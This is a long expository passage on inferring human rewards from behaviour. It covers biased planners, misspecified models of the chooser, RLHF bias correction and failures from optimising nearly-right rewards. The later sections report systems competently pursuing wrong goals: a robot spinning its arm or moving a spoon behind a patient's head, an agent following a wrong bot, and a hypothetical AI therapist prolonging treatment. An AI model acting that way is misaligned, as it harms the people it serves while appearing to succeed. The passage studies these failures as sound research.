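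Evans and colleagues call someone who fails to foresee this change of mind naive. A sophisticated planner foresees it and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop. An observer who assumed people make only random mistakes would find both walks hard to explain, because the naive walker takes an inefficient route to the donuts and the sophisticated one takes an inefficient route to the café.

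Their model starts with a prior over the person's rewards, beliefs, strength of discounting, amount of random error and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent. It updates all of these together by Bayes' rule. In one test, a person chose donuts twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts.

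Evans and colleagues had no independent record of what the walker wanted, so they compared the model with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which is hardly different from an even split given the 7-point margin of error. A separate experiment gave clearer support. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously favoured the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Other people, who saw a single walk without this background, more often gave explanations based on a false belief or a plain preference. For example, someone who took the long way round might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

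The model avoids the impossibility result because its list of planners is short. No planner on the list deliberately chooses the worst option or completely ignores its reward. Excluding such planners is a normative assumption, and the experiments suggest that people make a similar one. But the list must include the person's actual bias. Rawat and Rust note that economists' models usually assume people know the true dynamics. Such models would infer the wrong preferences from the choices of a commuter who wrongly thinks her connection is unreliable.

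Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, fix the reward and infer the bias. Their simulated drivers decide which objects to pay attention to, then plan as if the others were not there. A driver who crosses a patch of ice might not mind the risk of skidding, or she might have ignored the ice. Because the reward is given, the researchers can infer that she ignored it. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 short drives. The more dangerous bias, a tendency to ignore parked cars, was harder to detect than a tendency to ignore traffic cones. Hitting a parked car lost a driver 100 points and hitting a cone lost her 10, so drivers had such a strong reason to notice parked cars that the bias seldom affected what they did.

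### Learning the biases from data

If we don't know which biases to list, we could try to learn the planner itself. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using a neural network that imitates planning. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the reversed pair, since someone could reliably pursue the opposite of what they want. The researchers therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions.

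One assumption was that we know the person's reward in some tasks. The network learned the planner from those tasks, and the researchers then held the planner fixed and adjusted the reward in each new task until the network reproduced the observed behaviour. The other assumption was that people are close to optimal. Under this assumption, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and the researchers then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

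The experiments used 8,000 simulated demonstrations in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Some demonstrators were optimal, and others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type had one version that always followed its plan and another that sometimes made random mistakes. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward, averaged over the six demonstrators in each column.

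| Method | Without random mistakes | With random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% |

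Both of the main learning methods did better on average than assuming that demonstrators were optimal or Boltzmann-rational, but mostly because they coped both with demonstrators who made random mistakes and with those who didn't. For demonstrators without random mistakes, learning the planner was no better than assuming it was optimal. The clearest sign that a network had learned a systematic bias came from hyperbolic discounters who also made random mistakes. For these demonstrators, a planner learned from other tasks with known rewards led to about 99% of the maximum reward, compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann-rational assumption. Learning the planner and the rewards together gave no improvement for them.

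Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases gained much less than was lost by replacing exact planning with a network. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner led to 98% of the maximum and learned planners to about 87%. The last row of the table supports their conclusion for demonstrators without random mistakes, but the exact planner did far worse when demonstrators made random mistakes that it did not account for.

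The row with no starting point illustrates the impossibility result. The network without an initial assumption that people are roughly rational predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids, against 64% for the version that started from optimal, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and also relies on tasks with known rewards. Its method learns to go directly from behaviour to reward, rather than learning a planner and then working backwards through it. This avoids having to build a good artificial planner, but somebody still has to supply the rewards for the training tasks. A researcher can look them up for a simulated demonstrator, but for a person we would have to decide what she wanted in those tasks, and that decision would shape every later inference. We would also have to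 assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes in the tasks we cannot label, although people often have different habits for different activities.

### When people are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Someone new to cinema may watch a few films of every kind before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what we can infer from such a person's choices. They first assume only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. We can then find out what she likes best, and recommending whatever she chose last time works almost as well as her own choices. But they prove that no method can reliably recover the rest of her reward. Once she has settled on thrillers, we don't learn whether she finds comedies nearly as good or hates them.

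If we instead assume that she gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational, with a known β, we can recover her whole reward up to a constant when each choice stands alone. As before, we can infer how much reward she loses by a mistake, here choosing a comedy, from how often she makes it.

Other mistakes persist. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who learn from distorted experiences. Suppose a diner is choosing between two restaurants, where 40% and 60% of the meals are good. He remembers every good meal correctly but remembers half of the bad ones as good, so he thinks 70% and 80% of the meals are good. A diner with an accurate memory would behave the same way if the restaurants really were that good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only a diner's choices can do no better than guess which of the two diners he is watching, however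 long he watches.

Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, where the diner discounts a bad meal more heavily the more he already trusts the restaurant. He may then keep going to the worse restaurant for ever. An observer who can interfere could give him a long run of bad meals there. An unbiased diner would eventually lose faith in the restaurant, whereas one with a strong enough confirmation bias and enough initial trust would probably go back. They calculate how many bad meals are enough to tell the two apart with a chosen reliability. The test can fail for other biases. A diner who overlooks some good meals but no bad ones would react to the bad run just as an unbiased diner would.

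Even where the test works, it assumes that the diner wants good meals. If he might also be loyal to the owner, his return after several bad dinners would not show that he had misjudged the food.

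## How much error an inaccurate model of the chooser causes

Behaviour alone does not show how a person makes mistakes, so we have to assume a behavioural model, which will always be at least slightly wrong, or misspecified. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward, better psychology would steadily improve the rewards we infer. But a slightly wrong model might lead to a badly wrong reward, and then no realistic amount of psychology would be enough. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each view.

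### Putting it off for nine days

Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1 on the day she does it and later brings her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. We watch her work or relax each day and try to infer R.

A perfect planner would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting only shrinks the reward. Alice relaxes on the first day. If we assume she is optimal apart from random mistakes, this is evidence that R is less than 1, and each further day of relaxing adds to that evidence. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, the probability inferred under this assumption that Alice does not care about the task was very high after six days.

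But suppose she discounts hyperbolically, by the same 1/(1 + d) rule as the woman walking to lunch. Let R be 2.5, arriving the day after she works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off, even though the reward is two and a half times the effort. She makes the same comparison every day until the last, when she does the work because the only alternative is to give up the reward.

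Steinhardt and Evans also ran a model that allows for this kind of discounting. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. This doesn't show that she does care, because someone indifferent to the task would also relax for the first eight days. Still, an assistant using the first model might cancel her reminders on day six, while one using the second would have reason to keep them.

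When Alice finally does the work, the first model's estimate of R returns roughly to where it was before we observed any of her choices. The model assumes perfect planning, under which no reward explains eight days of relaxing followed by work, so it fits the whole record as very noisy choice.

A wrong assumption about the chooser's beliefs can cause similar errors. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may think it works, or he may have picked up the wrong bottle. If we assume he is fully informed and careful, we have to conclude that he wants the side-effects.

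### Options the person never considered

To learn from a choice, we also need to know what the person could have chosen instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts was on the same shelf, but its packaging was dull and she never noticed it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

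They tested such errors in simulated grids containing lava, using a robot that learned from one demonstrated route. The person always chose the best route she considered, but the robot was wrong about which routes she considered. The median regret, measured against what the robot would have done if it had known her real options, was zero in every class of error they tried. The error often changed the robot's beliefs, but not enough to change its route.

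One theorem in the paper gives conditions under which these errors do no harm on average. Suppose a shopper would buy the same item whether she saw shelf X or shelf Y. If a robot does worse by assuming Y when she saw X, it does better by the same amount by assuming X when she saw Y. When the two cases are equally likely, the gains and losses cancel. The theorem doesn't cover the peanut example, because the shopper would have bought the cheaper pack if she had seen it.

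The largest losses came when the robot wrongly thought the person could choose the best option and also missed some of the options she had. Suppose a diner orders boiled cabbage, the dish he likes least on the menu, because the kitchen has nothing else left except tripe, which isn't on the menu and which he likes even less. A robot that has read the menu but doesn't know what the kitchen has left will conclude that he prefers cabbage to every other dish, and so infer something close to the opposite of his tastes.

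A more natural error also did considerable harm. In one grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests an end. The best of these routes was long and crossed some lava. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava, and its regret was 0.666.

### Biases that help if we know about them

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much different biases interfere with reward inference. They simulated eight kinds of chooser by altering the equation that defines the value of a state. Some choosers made Boltzmann-rational mistakes or were short-sighted in one of three ways. Others were optimistic or pessimistic, misjudged how much chance affects outcomes, felt gains and losses unequally (prospect bias), or judged an experience by its best moment instead of its total reward.

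In 20 random problems with ten states each, the learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates after seeing up to 30 actions. When the learner knew the chooser's bias exactly, every kind of bias except prospect bias made the reward easier to infer, at some strength, than perfect planning did. Optimism helped most, followed by a tendency to treat all the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann-rational mistakes.

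A chooser's biases can help us infer her rewards, because a perfect planner often does the same thing under many different rewards. In one grid, a perfect planner walks round a hole to collect a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward when it is worth 1, so we can tell its value from her route.

They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged under all four rewards. The second column of the table converts the reported log loss into a geometric mean probability. The last two columns come from a different inference algorithm.

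| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability given to the true reward | Similarity of inferred and true weights (1 = same direction) | Normalised reward from driving by the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four candidates, 25% is what we would get by guessing, so the most far-sighted driver taught the learner almost nothing.

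These results hold only if the learner knows about the bias. When it treated every chooser as Boltzmann-rational, the loss in accuracy was much larger than any difference between the biases. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

A short calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a woman can collect a nearby reward worth 1 or walk further to another that we think is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The distant reward is actually worth 4, but it is beyond the distance she plans for, so she takes the nearby one. Suppose also that we wrongly assume she considers both rewards, and that we model her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 and no discounting. Under this model, if the distant reward were worth 4, she would take the nearby one with a probability of about e⁻³⁰. After a single walk, our probability that the distant reward is worth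 4 therefore falls from one half to about one in ten trillion. If we had known how far ahead she plans, we would have kept it at one half, because her choice did not depend on the distant reward.

A learner with an approximately correct model of the chooser often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. This was usually true when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It was also true when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning distance and a low discount factor.

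These choosers were all simulated, so the true rewards were known. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out that real people's reports of their own rewards might be biased too.

### When a small error in the model stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan ask whether the error in the inferred reward can be bounded by the error in the model of the person. They estimate the reward parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed policy π̃. The person's actual policy is π*, and their true reward parameters are θ*. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the two policies.

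Their Theorem 2 is discouraging. Take any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any ε > 0. There is then some possible person whose policy is within ε of the assumed one in every state and for every reward, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × (the largest squared distance between any two permitted values of θ).

The recorded actions are also the most likely ones for this person, so an unlikely record is not supposed to explain the error.

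A simplified version of their example shows how this works. A woman picks a number between 0 and 1, and we record one choice, very close to 1. We infer that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes low ones, but she is also attracted to numbers in an interval a trillionth wide around the one we recorded. This attraction multiplies the probability density there by a billion. She still picks a number from the interval less than once in a thousand times, so her policy is almost the same as the one we assumed for someone who likes low numbers. Yet the density is highest inside the interval, so the recorded number counts as "most likely".

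Nobody has tastes like this, and Hong and colleagues say that their construction is unlikely to occur in practice. It needs a bias located exactly at the actions we happened to record. Their Theorem 3 therefore averages over possible records and adds a condition called strong log-concavity. With a constant c > 0, the condition requires the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, to curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola −cθ²/2. Then

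E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where the divergence on the right is averaged over the states the person visits and calculated for her true reward only.

We can see why this holds by imagining unlimited data. The average log-likelihood under the assumed model peaks at θ̃. At θ*, it is lower than the average log-likelihood under the person's own policy by exactly the KL divergence. No model can have a higher average log-likelihood than her own policy, so the peak is at most one KL divergence above the value at θ*. By the curvature condition, the peak is also at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² above that value. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

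The limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the error itself. If c is small, the behaviour barely depends on the reward and the bound is weak.

Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity with a choice of ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to switch to vanilla. Many models of choice have this property, but not all do. In a small grid they describe, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. If we see someone go up, we can't tell whether θ is low or high.

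They also bound the divergence for two particular errors. If the person and the model differ about the dynamics by at most Δ (the summed difference in probabilities for any one action), the divergence is at most

2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. If they differ about the discount factor, the limit is 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)). Both limits shrink to zero with the error, but they can be very loose. Consider again the woman who travels between home and the office, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose we think that one trip to the office in a hundred fails, although none does and she knows it. Then Δ is 0.02 and the limit is 8, which would allow her typical choices to be about 3,000 times as probable under her own policy as under our model. The actual divergence is about a millionth.

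### Tests on grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues checked these results on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal earned 3, and stopping earlier at a waypoint earned 1. The learner had to infer the goal's reward. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and some squares held lava. One simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping and so headed for the goal too readily. Another was short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. As each bias grew from zero, the error in the inferred reward rose with the policy divergence, and small divergences always produced small errors. The size of a false belief predicted the error less reliably, because the same belief changed behaviour more in one grid than in another.

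They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each data set had 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The reward error again grew smoothly with the divergence.

For the test on human data, ten people played a version of the game with simplified controls. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten, treated it as the true human policy, and inferred the pad's position under a series of assumed models. These models mixed near-optimal play with the human policy in varying proportions, from entirely near-optimal to entirely human. The error shrank smoothly as the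 assumed model approached the human policy.

This avoids the difficulty that Chan, Critch and Dragan raised, because the researchers placed the pad themselves and so knew what the players were aiming for. The result is encouraging evidence that ordinary human error is not adversarial in the way Theorem 2 requires. But the pad's position was the only unknown, which left little room for ambiguity. The models were also improved by borrowing from the policy they were meant to approximate, so the changes were guaranteed to move them in the right direction. A psychologist who revises a theory of human planning has no such guarantee.

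### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate say that a model tolerates an error if every reward that fits the behaviour is good enough, whatever the true reward is. This requires more than a small error on average. As before, a reward is "good enough" if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies the same way. Their Theorems 56 to 59 cover the three standard models.

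| Model we assume | People for whom we still get the right optimal policies | People for whom we still get the right order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Anyone who may take any action but is most likely to take the best one | Only Boltzmann-rational people with a different β |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | Only entropy-regularised people with a different β |
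| Always optimal | Nobody else | Nobody else |

As we saw earlier, a wrong β only changes the scale of the reward. This doesn't affect the decisions we would make for a single person, but it could matter if we had to weigh one person's interests against another's.

The first row of the table covers more cases than it may seem to. A person can be careful about some decisions and careless about others, and the Boltzmann-rational model will still give the right optimal policies, provided the best action is always the one she takes most often. Alice does not meet this condition, because she relaxes on eight days when working would be better.

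Confusing two standard models of the chooser, the entropy-regularised and the Boltzmann-rational, can reverse a recommendation. The driver in the earlier example chooses between a road with one route and a shared road that later splits into two. If she is entropy-regularised with β = 1, and the single route is better by 0.2, she still takes the shared road 62% of the time because she values having two ways to continue. If we assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, we infer that the routes along the shared road are better by about 0.5, and we send her the wrong way.

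Errors about the dynamics or the discount factor are worse. Theorem 62 covers any model in which behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action, including all three standard models. Such a model cannot guarantee the right optimal policies if we are wrong about the dynamics the person has in mind, even in a single state. Theorem 63 gives the same result for a wrong discount factor, if potential shaping leaves the person's behaviour unchanged and actions have some effect on what happens next.

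We can see why from the woman's trips to the office. Suppose we assume that one trip in a hundred fails, when in fact none does. One reward that fits her behaviour under this assumption differs from her true reward only in giving her 0.006 for setting out instead of 0. But we can add potential shaping to it, and the extra terms cancel only under the dynamics we assumed. If the office has a potential of −1,000, the reward becomes about −891 for setting out, 101 for an hour at the office and 1,000 for going home. Because every trip actually succeeds, the terms don't cancel, and they leave a bonus of 9 for each trip to the office. From home, going to the office and staying there then appears to be worth 18, but travelling back and forth for ever appears to be worth 47. An assistant that used this reward with accurate dynamics would keep her travelling back and forth for ever, although that plan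 is worth 0 by her true reward.

The errors need not shrink as our assumptions become more accurate. Theorems 73 and 74 show that we cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and the true reward, on a scale where 1 means opposite rankings, however small our mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor. Skalse and Abate also argue that knowing something about the true reward would not make such a guarantee possible, because for every reward there are very different rewards that fit the same behaviour.

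Another of their results, Theorem 72, depends on an unusual case. It says that if behaviour changes continuously with the reward, then arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. The proof uses people who hardly care about anything. Suppose someone with β = 1 prefers tea to coffee by 0.001. She chooses tea 50.025% of the time, so a tiny change in how often she chooses it could make us think that she prefers coffee. Skalse and Abate accept that we could rule out such people by requiring rewards to have a minimum size.

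### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Hong and colleagues conclude that more accurate models of people lead to more accurate inferred rewards, and Skalse and Abate conclude that even very small errors in the model can ruin the inference. Both conclusions are right, and they don't conflict because the two papers prove different things.

The most important difference is that Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify θ* uniquely if we had the right model. They call this assumption "rather strong" and make it to study misspecification separately. In our example, the assumption rules out the potential of −1,000. Suppose we already know the woman's other rewards and have to infer only what an hour at the office is worth. If we wrongly assume that one trip in a hundred fails, our estimate is 0.998 instead of 1. If all four rewards are unknown, the same mistake could lead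 us to send her back and forth for ever.

Theorem 3 also concerns an average over possible data sets, while Theorems 62 and 63 require every compatible reward to be acceptable. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to return one with an entry of 1,000. As with transfer, though, this protects only against small mistakes about the dynamics.

The measures of error also differ. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, while Skalse and Abate measure disagreement about which policies are better. Potential shaping shows that two rewards can rank every policy the same way even when their parameters are far apart, and the tea drinker example shows that two rewards can rank the policies in opposite orders even when their parameters are very close. Hong and colleagues do not try to bound regret, because some new environment could always amplify a small disagreement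 between the rewards.

Their bound is therefore most useful for problems like Lunar Lander, where we know the form of the reward and only a few numbers are unknown. Most proposals for learning human values involve a far more flexible reward, and much of it would remain undetermined even with a perfect model of the chooser. A better model would make our estimate of the identified part more accurate but leave the rest undetermined.

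### Limiting the damage

More data does not correct a wrong assumption. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), a simulated learner inferred rewards from comparisons between trajectories while holding a slightly wrong belief about the state of the world. More comparisons reduced the error due to chance, but the error due to the wrong belief remained.

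The same problem affects language models trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The standard method assumes Boltzmann-rational judges with a single β, so it treats every bias as random noise. Suppose three judges in four prefer an answer that appeals to a common fallacy. With β = 1, the method estimates that this answer is better by log 3, or about 1.1, and further judgements of the same kind only make this estimate more certain.

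Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. Another language model estimates the probability D that bias influenced the judgement, and they set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(τ − D))),

where τ is the probability at which a judgement starts to lose much of its weight and k controls how sharply it does so. If the biased judgements in our example received a β of 0.1 and the others a β of 1, the method would favour the sound answer by about 1.6, although three-quarters of the judges had rejected it.

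They tested this on two collections of questions, one of 205 and the other of about 30,000, designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. They report that models trained this way chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained with a fixed β, without getting worse at unrelated tasks. But they constructed the biased judgements themselves, usually marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one, and real judges may be biased in ways that are harder to recognise. The method also requires someone to decide what counts as a bias, and for the larger collection it needed 20 labelled examples of each bias because the language model sometimes mistook the sound answer for the biased one.

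*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who evaluate an AI system without seeing everything it does. If we know exactly how they form beliefs from what they see, we can recover what they value up to an ambiguity that the paper describes precisely, and in some cases no ambiguity remains. This result does not show how to obtain such an exact model of their beliefs.

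We could also assume less, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does by replacing the noise model with an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. It keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator loses more than their limit. If the jam maker who bought 6 kilos of cherries and 4 of apples at equal prices chose perfectly, cherries were worth at least as much to her as apples. If we allow her to lose up to the value of 2 kilos of apples, cherries could be worth as little as two-thirds as much as apples.

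A generous limit on lost reward leaves more candidate rewards in the set, and one that is too strict may exclude the true reward. The limits have to come from outside the data, because we can't tell how much reward someone is losing until we know what they want.

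## Optimising an inferred reward that is nearly right

Even a good behavioural model leaves some error in the inferred reward. How much harm that error does depends on whether we use the reward to predict a person's choices or to choose for her.

Suppose a woman has a 1 in 100 chance of winning a trip to an island each day she is at home. When she wins, she spends the next day at the airport and the day after on the island, then goes home. She values a day at home at 0, a day at the airport at −1 and a day on the island at 20. She could stay at the airport as long as she liked, but she always flies.

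Now suppose we infer all of this correctly, except that we think a day at the airport is worth 1 instead of −1. She spends just under 1% of her days there, so our average error over her days is only 0.02. But an assistant that maximises the inferred reward will keep her at the airport for ever. By that reward, waiting there is worth 1 a day, while flying is worth 0.21 a day on average because of the long wait for the next win. By her true reward, waiting is worth −1 a day and flying 0.19.

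Let r be the true reward, r̂ the inferred one, π* the best policy under r, and π̂ the best policy under r̂. Writing E for the average per day, the regret is

E[r under π*] − E[r under π̂] = E[r − r̂ under π*] + (E[r̂ under π*] − E[r̂ under π̂]) + E[r̂ − r under π̂].

The middle term cannot be positive, because π̂ maximises r̂. The regret is therefore at most the average error along the best policy plus the average error along the policy the assistant chooses. For the woman, these errors are 0.02 and 2, and the regret is 1.19. Testing the inferred reward on her own days measures only the first error. Optimising r̂ then picks a policy that spends its time where r̂ is too high.

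A low enough average error does guarantee low regret. If the rarest state makes up a share p of the data and the average error is δ, the error in any state is at most δ/p, so the regret is at most 2δ/p. Here p is 0.0098, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.0005. If some states never appear in the data, even an average error of zero doesn't guarantee low regret.

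### Taking a means for an end

The numbers in this story come from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Their version has three abstract states: a common state (home), an instrumental goal (the airport) and a terminal goal (the island). The chance of leaving the common state is ε, and the terminal goal is worth M. Someone who always moves on spends a share 1/(1 + 2ε) of her time in the common state and ε/(1 + 2ε) in each of the others, so her average reward is

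ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, this is 0.19/1.02, or about 0.186. Staying at the instrumental goal gives an average of −1, the worst any policy can have.

An observer could easily think that the woman likes airports, because she is delighted whenever she gets to go to one. This would be the same mistake as thinking that someone enjoys 99 days of boring work when she does it for a later goal.

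The standard way to learn a reward from comparisons assumes that people judge two short stretches of behaviour by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state in which each stretch ends. Since the process never ends and has no discounting, they measure value relative to the long-run average reward. Compared with being at home today, the woman is 18.63 better off in total if she is at the airport and 19.81 better off if she is on the island.

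Their Theorem 2 concerns comparisons between single steps from the same state. If such comparisons link all the states and we have unlimited data, the standard method returns these values, up to a constant, as the reward. We would infer that home is worth 0 to the woman, the airport 18.63 and the island 19.81. This reward gives the right probability for every comparison, including the 77% chance that she would choose the island over another day at the airport. But an assistant that maximises it will keep her at the airport, which seems to be worth 18.63 a day, compared with 0.38 a day for flying. The value of being at the airport already includes the trip to the island, so adding it for every day she waits counts the same trip repeatedly. Potential shaping avoids this mistake because it subtracts the potential of each state when the next step begins.

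Theorem 3 shows that this happens in the three-state example for any ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/100, the island only has to be worth more than about 1.01.

Theorem 1 covers rewards that are only partly confused with value. Suppose that, apart from its scale and an added constant, the inferred reward is

(1 − κ) × true reward + κ × value.

The best policy under this reward stays at the instrumental goal, however small κ is, if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof requires M to be above 9/κ², which is 900 when κ is 10%. In our example, a direct calculation gives a much lower threshold. When M is 20, the assistant keeps the woman at the airport if κ exceeds 6.1%, because the inferred reward for a day there is then above 0.2. If her chance of winning the draw were one in two, κ would have to exceed 63%. So a slight confusion does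 the most damage when people can rarely get what they want but can repeat the step before it as often as they like.

Theorems 1 and 3 apply only to this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for real rewards. When people compare longer stretches, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

Something similar has happened in practice, though. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ends the game. The agent stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer.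 A system that had learned to value the short exercises for their own sake might repeat them indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming. Its developer would presumably notice and correct this, but the system could then come to value some other intermediate step.

### Features that happen to go together

A learned reward can also be wrong because two features were correlated in the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. The researchers used a known reward to label the better trajectory in each of 52,326 pairs, trained a neural network to predict the labels, and trained a robot to maximise the network's reward. The table compares the network's accuracy on new pairs with how often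 the robot succeeded.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the unsuccessful robot scored higher on the learned reward than a robot trained on the true reward. The unsuccessful robots had therefore optimised well, and they failed because the learned reward was wrong.

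In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation correlated slightly with high reward, and the robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any of the recordings.

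Higher accuracy did not reliably improve the robot's behaviour. One network with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than another that was trained on less data and had an accuracy of 98.5%. When the simulated judges made random errors, the network predicted new comparisons at least as well as it did with perfect judges, but the robot did much worse. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from the judges who made errors were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards learned from perfect judges. They were further from it in the states the robot went on to visit, as in the airport example.

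Missing information caused another failure. When the reward network could not observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4% of the time. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. A policy may therefore need less information to perform a task than we need to learn the task's reward.

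Removing irrelevant features helped greatly in the reaching task. It did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, does matter to the patient. In one test, a penalty for straying from the training data made the results worse, since the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues think collecting new comparisons as the robot learns is more promising, though they explored this only briefly. Doing so would add the robot's own behaviour to the data, much as DAgger does for imitation learning.

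These experiments show that high accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule out the problem. The researchers chose tasks that exhibit it, so the results cannot tell us how common it is.

### When the reward is right but the policy is not

A system can also pursue the wrong goal after training on a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right. Agents rewarded for getting the coin could learn to run to the right instead.

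In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this failure as one in which a system in a new situation remains capable of the intended task but competently does something else. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed the bot, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

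We can tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training. The spinning arm gets a high score from its learned reward, so that reward needs correcting. The agent that follows the wrong bot gets a low score, so its reward was right and its training was too narrow. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, the agent played 200-step games and kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on 100-step games solved the problem without changing the reward. A policy trained on an inferred reward could have both failures at once.

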